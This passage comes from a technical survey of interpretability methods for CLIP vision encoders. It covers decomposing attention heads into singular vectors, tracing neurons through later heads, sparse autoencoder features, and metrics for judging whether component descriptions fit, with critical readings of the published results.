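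For head L23H8 of an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, COMP with five concepts per vector describes the strongest write direction as "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15), "scarlet reds" (0.15) and "red background" (0.14). The lists for the next four directions are about purple, blue, orange, and a mixture of yellow and blue. These lists suggest that the head distinguishes hues, which the label "colours" alone would not show. Gentile and colleagues also found colour heads in a smaller and a larger OpenCLIP model.

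#### Fit against coherence

Fidelity was measured as the cosine similarity between a vector and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts. For interpretability, GPT-5-mini, a language model, rated each list from 1 (unrelated concepts) to 5 (one clear theme). Three ways of choosing 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts were compared. Taking the concepts most similar to the vector gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions. Longer lists hardly helped, because the extra concepts were near-duplicates. Plain matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors well, but its lists were less coherent even at five concepts. COMP came between the two on both measures and gave the best compromise. This pattern held in each of the last four layers, and scores rose towards the end of the network.

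Even with 50 concepts, no method reconstructed every vector completely. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some vectors also contain information that no concept describes. However, replacing the singular vectors of the last layer with their reconstructions hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on several datasets.

The fidelity scores need a baseline because the concept pool is very large, with about 1.35 million entries from ConceptNet, a network of general knowledge. If these entries were random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best match for any target would have a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with it, and a sum of 50 well-chosen entries could reach nearly 0.9. Real concept vectors are concentrated in some directions and sparse in others, so the figure for a random target would be lower. Running COMP on random directions would show how much of the fidelity comes from the size of the pool.

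#### Editing single directions

An edit changes only some of the strengths σᵢ. Gentile and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with backgrounds that don't match the birds' habitats. They had GPT-5-mini rate the concept lists of all 4,096 singular vectors in the last four layers for how clearly they described an outdoor location, then set the strength of every vector rated 3 or higher to zero.

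| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, using TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Singular vectors removed, using SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is good evidence that the lists identify directions CLIP uses for backgrounds, since removing the same number of directions at random made the model slightly worse. It is weaker evidence that the smaller units were needed, because removing whole heads had already raised worst-group accuracy by 20.1 points, and removing singular vectors instead raised it by another 2.6.

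Other edits had smaller effects. One, meant to improve classification, strengthened directions whose concepts resembled the task's and weakened the rest by up to a fifth. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random rescaling slightly lowered accuracy on all three. The third edit was meant to make searches return safe content even when the query was unsafe. It set the most clearly unsafe directions to zero and gave borderline ones a strength of −1, which reversed their effect. The share of searches with the right safe item in the top ten rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%, although it did worse than the edited model on safe queries. Unsafe content is apparently not confined to a few late directions.

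Gentile and colleagues also used the method to study fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the value and output matrices of the last four layers on datasets of flowers, pets or birds, and the write directions barely changed. They then decomposed the difference between the old and new matrices. Most of the resulting directions corresponded to concepts from the new task, such as "alpine flowers" for flowers and "english bulldog" for pets.

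#### How far the method does without data

SITH, which Gentile and colleagues call data-free, computes its singular vectors from the weights alone, so a lack of X-rays in a dataset can't make it miss an X-ray direction, as it could with TextSpan. But describing the vectors still requires data. The average image vector comes from a collection of 12 million captioned pictures, and the concept pool limits the possible descriptions. In their comparison of four pools, ConceptNet gave the best reconstructions, but it contains some very odd entries. For the read direction paired with "red" in L23H8, the top concept is "ground zeroes", and the yellow theme is clear only from the entries below it.

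COMP also favors coherent lists, so a coherent list isn't evidence that the vector has one meaning. Plain matching pursuit fit the same vectors better but gave less coherent lists. Some of the concepts COMP discarded may describe a real part of what the vector does. It would be safer to publish both lists and check whether the theme remains when λ is zero.

Another problem is that a singular vector has no fixed sign. Reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged, and when a token has a negative inner product with uᵢ, the head writes in the direction of −vᵢ. COMP allows only positive weights, so it would describe −vᵢ with a different list. The "red" direction of L23H8 might matter mainly for images that it pushes away from red, and the published list would not show this.

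The pairs of read and write directions make the question more pressing. In L23H8, one pair reads something yellowish and writes "red", and another reads yellow and writes blue. In L22H2, a head for locations, the strongest pair reads "house rooms" and writes "outdoor locations". Gentile and colleagues describe such pairs as semantically aligned because both sides share a theme. If the labels are taken literally, though, the head in L22H2 counteracts the information it reads instead of passing it on. The mismatch may instead come from the labelling method, because the final projection is meant for vectors from the end of the network and applying it to a read direction is only an approximation. Reconstructions of read directions were also somewhat worse. One could settle the matter by measuring whether photographs of rooms make this head write towards "outdoor locations" or away from it.

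That measurement requires images, because weights alone don't show which directions real pictures use. In the flag and zebra example, the "red" piece is four times as strong as the "stripes" piece, but it contributes nothing on a collection of zebras. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that a direction's effect also depends on the tokens and the attention weights. When two strengths are nearly equal, the directions also become somewhat arbitrary, since any rotation of the pair describes the matrix almost as well. For example, a head could have separate pieces for red and for stripes, but the decomposition could return two mixtures of them.

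The descriptions were checked against photographs by retrieving the images whose class token at the head's layer was most similar to each singular vector. A vision-language model rated how well the images matched the concepts and gave SITH higher scores than TextSpan. However, the class token also contains the output of every earlier component, so a red photograph can rank highly even if the head wrote nothing to the token. The rating was also lenient, since the prompt told the model that a connection could be abstract or metaphorical.

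### Neurons that act through later heads

A neuron's output is simpler than a head's, since whatever it adds to a token lies along one line. But MLP neurons in CLIP's vision transformer have almost no direct effect on the image vector, so comparing that line with text tells us little. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore follow a neuron's output through the later attention heads, each of which takes it from the tokens, transforms it, and adds the result to the class token. They call the sum of these contributions the neuron's second-order effect.

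Let w be the vector that the neuron adds to a token when its activation is 1, and pᵢ its activation at token i. With a later head's attention weight αᵢ, its value-output matrix W_VO and the projection P, as in the formula for a head's direct contribution, the second-order effect on image I is

φ(I) = Σ (pᵢ·αᵢ)·(P·W_VO·w), summed over later layers, heads and tokens

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a vector that depends only on the weights. The neuron's output therefore has one fixed direction in the joint space for each later head. In the 12-layer ViT-B-32, two attention layers with 12 heads each follow layer 9, so each neuron in layer 9 has 24 such directions.

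Nothing in the formula requires these directions to agree, but one turns out to be enough for most purposes. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues collected the images with the largest second-order effects and found r, the direction along which those effects varied most. They then replaced φ(I) with

x(I)·r + b

where x(I) is a number for each image and b is the average effect. Doing this for every neuron in a layer caused a negligible drop in ImageNet accuracy. In layer 9, the main direction accounted for 48.2% of the variance, compared with 11.0% when they measured the neuron's effect through all routes at once. About half of the variance therefore lies in other directions, which the classification test hardly notices. A different task might depend on them.

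Each neuron's second-order effect is also concentrated on a few images. Accuracy barely changed when the effect was replaced with its average on all images except those where it was largest, but fell a lot when it was replaced only on the 100 images where it was largest. A typical neuron is estimated to matter for less than 2% of images. This is a reason to examine a neuron's top images, provided they are ranked by second-order effect rather than activation, because activation can be high at a token that later heads ignore.

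Once each neuron has a direction, matching pursuit can describe that direction with texts, as SITH does for singular vectors. Here the weights can be negative. The table gives the top four entries for two neurons in layer 9, from a pool of image descriptions and from a pool of 30,000 common English words. A minus sign means the neuron's direction points away from the text.

| Neuron | Image descriptions | Words |
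|---|---|---|
| 4 | Falling snowflakes, a person in extreme weather, −a bucket on a construction site, a holiday service | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 2914 | A stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity caricature, a Bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

Both pools connect neuron 4 with winter, and "closings" fits because snow can close schools. Neuron 2914 is harder to interpret. "Vehicles" covers the limousine and at least three of the words, but not the suit or the dog. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each neuron corresponds to several, often unrelated, concepts. But the full lists had 128 texts, and a list that long will nearly always include some unrelated ones, so its variety alone doesn't prove their conclusion.

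A better argument for the lists comes from using them to make CLIP misclassify pictures. If one neuron's list contains two unrelated things, adding one of them to a picture should push CLIP towards the other. Gandelsman and colleagues automatically generated pictures of objects that shared neurons with a wrong answer, and CLIP misclassified these pictures at a significant rate. The test could easily have failed if the lists were unrelated to the neurons' outputs.

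The method counts only one kind of route, so it leaves out a neuron's effects on later MLP blocks and any effects that pass through two attention layers in succession. It also treats the attention weights as fixed.

#### Pairs of neurons and heads

Edmund Bu and Yossi Gandelsman took the idea a step further in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. The neurons of the last convolutional layer feed into the attention layer at the end of CLIP's ResNet encoders. Instead of adding up what a neuron writes through all 48 heads of that layer, Bu and Gandelsman treat each combination of one neuron and one head as a separate unit with the contribution

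(Σ αᵢ·zᵢ)·W

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation at location i, αᵢ is the head's attention to that location, and W is the row of the head's value-output matrix that belongs to the neuron.

Bu and Gandelsman report that one direction per pair reproduces the full ImageNet accuracy of 70.7%. This follows from the formula, because a pair's contribution is always a number multiplied by the same row W. With one direction per whole neuron, accuracy fell to 66.9%, and with four it recovered only to 70.0%. So in this encoder, different heads turn the same neuron's output into noticeably different content, unlike in the vision transformer, where one direction per neuron was enough.

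For instance, neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its top texts are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". When Bu and Gandelsman ranked images by this neuron's contribution through head 21, the top images mostly showed clothing with butterflies on it. They found similar subdivisions in all six randomly chosen neurons. ChatGPT compared the images, and people checked the results.

The text descriptions missed these subdivisions. The pair's top text is "butterfly", and nothing in its list resembles clothing. Its direction is also much more similar to the vector for "butterfly" than to the one for "butterfly clothing". This may be because the pair's direction is fixed, so its specificity to clothing comes from where head 21 attends, which the direction doesn't encode. The text describes only the pair's content, so its selectivity has to be read from the images. Some pairs also respond to unrelated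 things, so this finer division doesn't guarantee one meaning per unit either.

They used the pairs to outline objects in photographs. For each class name, they chose the 20,000 pairs whose directions were most similar to the text. They multiplied each pair's map of where the neuron was active by its map of where the head's contribution matched the class name, then added up the products across pairs. The score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the average overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of the total area they cover.

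| Method on CLIP-ResNet | mIoU |
|---|---|
| MaskCLIP, an earlier method | 22.8% |
| Neuron maps only | 16.5% |
| Head maps only | 24.7% |
| Neuron and head maps multiplied | 26.2% |

Bu and Gandelsman report a 15% relative improvement, from 22.8% to 26.2%. The head maps alone gave more than half of it. Using only the 100 best-matching pairs gave 20.0%, less than the earlier method, although similarity to the text falls steeply further down the ranking. The improvement therefore depends on summing thousands of loosely related pairs, and is poor evidence that any one pair has the right label. The best method for CLIP's vision transformers reaches 40.1%.

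A smaller experiment is better evidence for the labels. Bu and Gandelsman measured the share of the image vector that came from the five pairs most similar to "yellow", using a dataset of cars from different years. Across the years, this share correlated with the proportion of yellow cars at 0.85 on average. For "convertible", the correlation was 0.71.

### Sparse autoencoders

The network's dimensions limit how many singular vectors and neurons it has. A head of ViT-L/14 has 64 singular vectors, however many properties it represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild CLIP's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. It can find more properties than there are dimensions, as long as only a few occur in any one image.

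For a token x, the SAE looks for an approximation

x ≈ Σ aⱼ·vⱼ + b

where each vⱼ is a learned direction, aⱼ is its activation on this token, and b is a constant vector. The SAE's encoder computes the activations, and its decoder stores the directions. One common design keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Another adds a penalty on the total size of the activations. Training then adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the squared distance between the token and its reconstruction. We can describe a learned direction, or sparse feature, using the images that activate it most, as we would a neuron.

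Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents red, stripes and snow as three arrows 120 degrees apart. If a picture has only snow, describing it with two perpendicular directions would usually take both, while an SAE with three features could use just one. SAE training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so one has to check whether those features correspond to anything a person would recognise.

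#### What the features of CLIP look like

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) used ImageNet to train SAEs on the class token after the last block of several CLIP models. Each SAE had 30,000 features, with at most 64 active at once. The loss compared tokens after scaling them to length 1, so it measured errors in direction. These features divide the whole class token rather than a single head, and one feature can combine the outputs of many heads and MLP blocks. Dividing one head would require training on that head alone, as with a transcoder in a later section.

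In ViT-L/14, only 17,455 of the 30,000 features were active on at least 20 images. Dreyer and colleagues measured how interpretable these were with a clarity score, which is high when a separate, smaller CLIP model represents a feature's top 20 images similarly. Most features had low activations and low clarity. Activation and clarity had a correlation of 0.75, so a strongly active feature was much more likely to have a recognisable theme. Features that fired more often also tended to be clearer, which conflicts with the common assumption that sparser features are easier to interpret. Papers on SAEs often show a few very clear features, which are not typical of the dictionary (the full set of learned directions).

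The same smaller CLIP model was used to label each feature. The label was the class name from ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, that was most similar to the average vector of the feature's top images. The features received 5,363 different labels, while the directions from principal component analysis received fewer than 500. Part of that difference arises because the class token has 1,024 dimensions, which limits principal component analysis to 1,024 directions and so to at most 1,024 labels.

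Every feature receives the best-matching label in the pool, even when no label fits. Dreyer and colleagues made use of these poor matches by searching for strongly active features that didn't match any class name well. They found features for clip art, video game scenes, maps of US states, car logos and watermarks, which a researcher could easily have left off a list of expected concepts.

#### From features to CLIP's answers

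A feature can have a clear theme without affecting the answer. Dreyer and colleagues estimated each feature's effect on the cosine similarity y between an image and a text with

Rⱼ = aⱼ·∂y/∂aⱼ

This multiplies the feature's activation by how sensitive the similarity is to it (the gradient), and approximates how much y would drop if the feature were switched off. A simpler method, the logit lens, compares the feature's direction with the text vector and ignores the activation, so it would give a "red" feature the same score on a fire engine and on a forest. The gradient also accounts for the rest of the image vector. If the image vector already points strongly along the feature's direction, adding more of the feature hardly changes the angle to the text vector.

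To check the estimates, they switched features off one at a time, starting with those estimated to matter most, and measured how quickly y fell. They also started with every feature off and switched features back on. Their score predicted the results of both tests better than the logit lens alone. Multiplying the logit lens by the activation worked about as well as their score in the first test but worse in the second, where interactions between features matter more.

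They then used the scores to find out why CLIP matches some images with the wrong class name. For every ImageNet class, they recorded how much each feature normally contributed on correct images. Next they took images from other classes that CLIP also matched closely with the name, and flagged any feature that contributed more than three standard deviations above its normal level. After checking the flagged features by hand, they had over 220 failures, which fell into four types:

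- Words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.
- Compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where part of the name can match the wrong picture.
- Written text in the image.
- Objects or backgrounds that often occur together with the class.

Longer prompts helped most with written text and less with distinguishing the meanings of a word. Larger models made fewer of these errors. Classifiers trained directly on CLIP's image vectors handled ambiguous names and written text better, but relied more on misleading backgrounds.

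These failures also affect the labels in this field, because TextSpan, SITH and the neuron methods all compare components with the same kind of text vectors. If a head's list contains "crane", the head may write something about birds, building sites or both, and the text vector doesn't distinguish these cases. Looking at the head's exemplars would usually show which is right. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the labels for sparse features, since the smaller CLIP model that assigned them may confuse the same words.

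Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, on the vectors of a CLIP model for skin images. One of the most influential features for "not melanoma" seemed to respond to a red tint in the picture. As this description predicts, adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on all other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier with random variation along that feature's direction, adding red reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

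#### Features that depend on the random seed

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries. This is a problem for role labels, because a "red tint" feature that appears in one run but not the next may be one of many convenient ways to divide up the activations rather than a part that CLIP uses. Gentile and colleagues give this instability as a reason to work with weights, which requires no random starting point.

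One proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, only allows directions that are weighted averages of a set of real data points. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that the published evidence for its stability is misleading because the compared runs started with the same decoder. Those runs may have stayed similar only because they started out identical. A test of whether the constraint itself produces stability would need to start from different decoders and check whether they converge during training.

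*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to standard SAE training, which lets the encoder and decoder change independently. It instead requires the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1. In Gemma 2 2B, a language model, this made the dictionaries from different seeds significantly more similar. Some instability remains, and the result still needs to be checked on CLIP.

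*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that the instability is limited to part of the dictionary. In its experiments on several language models, a large set of features reappeared across seeds, while a smaller set did not, even with longer training. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the stable set collapsed, so a feature that reappears probably reflects something the model learned. A plausible automatic label is weaker evidence of this, because automatic labelling could also produce plausible explanations for features that did not reappear.

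For CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes ConSDL, a different way of learning the dictionary, and compares it across training runs in nine settings. One test on a ViT-B/16 grouped similar directions into clusters and checked whether other runs produced clusters of the same size and position. ConSDL reproduced them more consistently than the alternatives did, and its advantage grew as the clusters became smaller. However, clusters can match even when individual features don't, since two runs could each have fifty directions for dogs but divide the dogs up differently. A claim about one feature's role therefore needs a check for that feature in a second SAE trained with another seed.

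## Scoring how well a description fits

Papers that describe hundreds of components usually also score the descriptions. Some scores measure coherence, or whether the texts or images behind a description share a theme. Others measure truth, or whether the component behaves as the description predicts. The imagined wire-fence head could have low coherence even though "pictures taken through a wire fence" describes it correctly. Another head might have five texts about cities but respond to the wide-angle look of travel photographs. Its texts would be coherent, but the name "Locations" would misdescribe what drives it.

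### Agreement among a head's texts

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* proposes two coherence scores, which it tests on heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models. TextSpan found texts that describe each head, and ChatGPT labeled the head with the property those texts had in common. The entanglement score is the average frequency with which heads share a label, and is zero if no two heads do. The association score is the proportion of heads for which a person judged that at least three of the texts fit the label.

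| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

The last four layers contain 48 heads in a ViT-B and 64 in a ViT-L, so the association scores correspond to 7 of 48 heads in the weakest model and 36 of 64 in the best. The other 28 heads in the best model have no label that fits most of their texts.

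Entanglement depends heavily on how broad the labels are. If ChatGPT calls four heads "deserts", "islands", "cities" and "countries", they share no label, but if it calls the same four "locations", they are fully entangled. The lower scores of the two ViT-L models are still somewhat surprising, because one would expect more repeated labels when there are more heads to label.

### Language models as judges

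*Pruning the Paradox*, by largely the same researchers, replaces the manual check with language models. ChatGPT again names the theme of a head's top five texts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet then each judge whether each text fits that theme. The Concept Consistency Score (CCS) is the number of texts, from 0 to 5, that all three models judge to fit. The paper calls a score of 5 high, 3 moderate, and 0 or 1 low.

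One head with a high score is labeled "People", and its texts describe siblings, a young person, three people, a woman, and a man. A low-scoring head is labeled "Professions", but its texts include descriptions of an Italian pizzeria, a motorsport race, and a leg.

To check the judges, one of the authors assessed 100 texts from three of the models. The paper reports the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

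κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.83. If the author and the judges each accepted 60% of the texts, they would agree on 52% by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that they agreed on about 91%. That is good agreement, although the check would have been stronger with raters who had not worked on the score. The agreement also concerns only whether a text fits a label, which the author and the judges could decide without looking at what the head does with an image.

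A more serious problem is that a vague label fits almost anything. Of the 13 heads in ViT-B-16-LAION with the maximum score, four are labelled "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", and another is labelled "Themes". Every sentence in the pool is a description, so these heads would score 5 whatever they did. The score is also based on the same five texts that ChatGPT used to invent the label. One could instead score the label on the next five texts. Running the whole procedure on sets of five random sentences would also show how often a head could reach 5 by chance.

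Both papers allow us to calculate the share of heads with at least three fitting texts, and the results are very different.

| Model | At least three, by hand | At least three, by judges | All five, by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
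| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The judges' shares are higher for every model, and more than four times as high for two of them, even though requiring three judges to agree should make a score stricter. The judges mostly agreed with the author who checked them, so they are probably not much more lenient than a person. It seems more likely that ChatGPT gave broader labels the second time or the researchers' standard changed. Either way, a statement such as "84% of heads are interpretable" depends on choices that have little to do with the model.

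### Removing the heads that score highest

*Pruning the Paradox* also tests whether consistent heads affect the model's accuracy. It zeroes the attention weights of every head with a score of 5 and measures zero-shot accuracy, then does the same for the heads that score 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. The head counts are calculated from the share of heads that the paper reports for each score.

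| Model | Heads removed (high / low) | Unpruned | High-scoring removed | Low-scoring removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 8 / 4 | 75.68% | 71.31% | 73.61% |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 11 / 8 | 72.07% | 70.50% | 70.43% |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 78.10% | 63.93% | 76.44% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 13 / 6 | 82.82% | 78.91% | 75.38% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 86.94% | 86.29% | 85.97% |
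| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 21 / 3 | 88.29% | 86.48% | 88.19% |

On CIFAR-10, removing high-scoring heads did more damage than removing low-scoring ones in only three of the six models, although the paper says it consistently does more. In ViT-B-16-LAION, removing 6 low-scoring heads lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, while removing 13 high-scoring heads lowered it by 3.9. Low-scoring heads also mattered more in ViT-B-32-DataComp and ViT-L-14-OpenAI, but those differences are too small to mean much. On CIFAR-100 and Food-101, a set of food photographs, high-scoring heads mattered more in all six models. On Oxford-Pets, removing either group slightly improved the accuracy of both ViT-L models.

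The high-scoring group is always larger, so removing it should reduce accuracy more even if the score were meaningless. A second experiment controls for group size by removing the same number of random heads, chosen from those without a score of 5, and averaging over five draws. Removing the high-scoring heads still reduced accuracy more. But the paper does not mention matching the random heads by layer. Six of the ten high-scoring heads in ViT-B-16-OpenAI are in the last layer, where direct contributions tend to be large. Ten random heads from the other 38 in the last four layers would include only one or two from the last layer on average.

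These experiments test whether the model uses a head, and a drop in general accuracy is weak evidence about whether the head's label is right. One result from ViT-B-16-OpenAI is better evidence. Removing the location heads reduced accuracy on Country-211, which asks where a photograph was taken, from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. Only one of this model's high-scoring heads has the label "Locations". Removing all ten high-scoring heads reduced accuracy to 10.72%, so most of the loss came from removing the location heads, as expected from their label.

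The "paradox" in the title is that the same heads also seem to contribute to social bias. The researchers matched photographs of faces with prompts naming 104 occupations and measured MaxSkew, which is higher when one group is over-represented among the best matches. On the FairFace dataset, removing the high-scoring heads of ViT-B-16-OpenAI lowered MaxSkew for race from 64.61 to 55.55. Most of the other changes were smaller, and for ViT-L-14-OpenAI it rose slightly. The bias tables don't include results for removing low-scoring or random heads, so it's unclear whether removing any group of heads of that size would have had a similar effect.

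### The clarity of a set of images

One can also measure the coherence of a component's exemplars. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) defines clarity as how easy it is to see the common theme of a set of example images. To calculate it, one runs the exemplars through a separate model and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

clarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

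where vᵢ is the separate model's vector for image i. Dreyer and colleagues used a score of this kind for the sparse features in the previous section. It requires no labels and is fast enough for tens of thousands of features. The result needs comparing with the clarity of random sets of images, because CLIP's vectors for unrelated photographs are already fairly similar.

Average similarity can hide distinct groups among a feature's exemplars. Suppose 20 exemplars are ten sunsets and ten fire engines, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between the groups. The clarity, averaged over all 190 pairs, is (90 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 190 ≈ 0.59. Twenty loosely related street scenes, all with a similarity of 0.59 to each other, would have the same score. SemanticLens therefore has a separate measure, polysemanticity, for whether the exemplars contain several distinct themes.

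What counts as a theme depends largely on the choice of separate model. A CLIP model may place the spider neuron's photographs and written words close together because it links words with the things they name, which would give the neuron a high score. A model trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, would probably give it a low one. The opposite could happen with a neuron for V-shaped contours, since CLIP's training does little to make it represent foxes and pool tables similarly. If one CLIP model scores another's components, both models may confuse the same things, and a high score would partly reflect these shared errors.

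Using the model being studied to score the descriptions adds another problem. Every image vector includes the head's contribution, so choosing images for which that contribution is large along one direction automatically makes their vectors more similar. A simple fix is to use the decomposition to subtract the head's contribution from each image vector before calculating the similarities.

### Predicting what the component will do

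Testing whether a description is true requires a prediction that could fail. Researchers take images that weren't used to find the description and decide which ones it fits before measuring the component's response. For an attention head, they also have to choose a direction in advance.

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that most published evaluations compare two lists with one entry per input, one of the unit's activations and one of labels for whether the concept is present. The 19 studies they examined differ in the metric for comparing the lists, the source of the labels, the dataset, and whether an entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a word. The labels can come from annotators, a model, or the prompts used to generate the images.

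For language models, the whole procedure is often automatic. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes three stages: a language model writes an explanation of a feature, the explanation is scored on a prediction task, and the scores are combined. In the method OpenAI introduced in 2023, GPT-4 uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token, and the score depends on how well the predictions match the actual activations. EleutherAI's Delphi made scoring about 150 times cheaper by using open models and a simpler task, detecting which texts activate the feature.

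Such a test can go wrong if the scorer can get the answers right without the explanation. The title of *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) refers to structural shortcuts of this kind in evaluation data. For instance, if the activating images were all photographs and the others all drawings, a scorer could separate them without any information about what the unit responds to. A good control is to repeat the test with another unit's explanation. If the score hardly drops, it wasn't measuring how well the original explanation fits.

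### Testing with generated images

Collecting photographs for every possible description would take a long time. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, generate them instead. They give the description to a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, and run the resulting images through the network under study, together with a control set of ordinary photographs. They then compare the neuron's activations on the two sets using two metrics:

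- AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more than a random control image. It is 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one.
- MAD (mean activation difference) is the average activation on the generated images minus the average on the control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

If the generated images have an average activation of 3, and the control images have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, MAD is 4. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so, unlike MAD, it does not measure how large the difference is.

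One test of the method used output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct description is the name of the neuron's class. Average AUCs were 0.98 or 0.99 for correct names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for random names. The networks responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to real photographs of the same class.

They then scored descriptions of neurons in the second-to-last layer of six networks. The correct descriptions of these neurons are unknown. CLIP-Dissect had average AUCs from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT had averages from 0.73 to 0.96, but the comparison favours it because it chooses among a dataset's labels by maximising AUC. MILAN never exceeded 0.65 and was often close to chance. Its descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are hard to turn into an image. A low score may therefore mean that the description is wrong or only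 that the image generator couldn't draw it. Scores also tended to be lower for earlier layers, where neurons often respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words.

*LINE* (2026) still uses CoSy to benchmark its method of describing neurons. That method also generates images of candidate concepts. It therefore finds descriptions with the same kind of image that CoSy uses to test them, which may give it an advantage similar to INVERT's.

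CoSy would need some changes for CLIP's heads. One could measure ⟨c, t⟩ for a head's contribution c and the vector t of its description, but many heads might write a little towards "snow" when given a picture of snow. A high AUC would then show only that CLIP recognises snow. Comparing the head's scores with those of other heads on the same images would show whether it has a special role. Stable Diffusion XL also encodes its prompts with CLIP text encoders, so a word that CLIP misinterprets, such as "crane", could lead to the wrong test images.

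### Metrics that reward the wrong description

Even with correct labels, a badly chosen metric can make a useless description look good. Accuracy, the share of images on which the description and the unit agree, is a poor metric for units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 photographs. The description "wire fence" fits 30 photographs, including 8 of the 10 that activate the unit. "Submarine" fits 5 photographs, none of which activate the unit, yet its accuracy is higher, at 99.85% compared with 99.76% for "wire fence".

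| | "Wire fence" | "Submarine" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.76% | 99.85% |
| Correlation | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Intersection over union | 0.25 | 0 |

The description "submarine" has the higher accuracy because it is almost never true of a photograph and the unit is almost never active, so the two agree on nearly every image. Correlation and intersection over union are both higher for the better description. Intersection over union is the number of images where the unit is active and the description is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

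Other metrics fail when a description is too broad or too narrow. Recall is the share of images activating the unit that the description fits, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit. Suppose a unit responds to exactly the 20 dogs, five of them poodles, in a set of 1,000 photographs that also contains 180 other animals. The description "animal" has 100% recall but only 10% precision, while "poodle" has 100% precision but only 25% recall.

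| Description | Images it fits | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Dog | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 200 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For a unit that responds to dogs, "dog" and "animal" have the same recall. When people look at a unit's top images and say whether a label fits them, they are effectively measuring recall, so they cannot tell the two labels apart. Precision doesn't penalize labels that are too narrow, so it gives "poodle" the same score as "dog".

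Oikarinen and colleagues turned these weaknesses into two tests of the metrics. They started from a correct set of concept labels for each unit. For the missing labels test, they randomly deleted half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. For the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. They ran both tests in eight settings with vision and language models, and the table shows how often the score dropped noticeably.

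| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |

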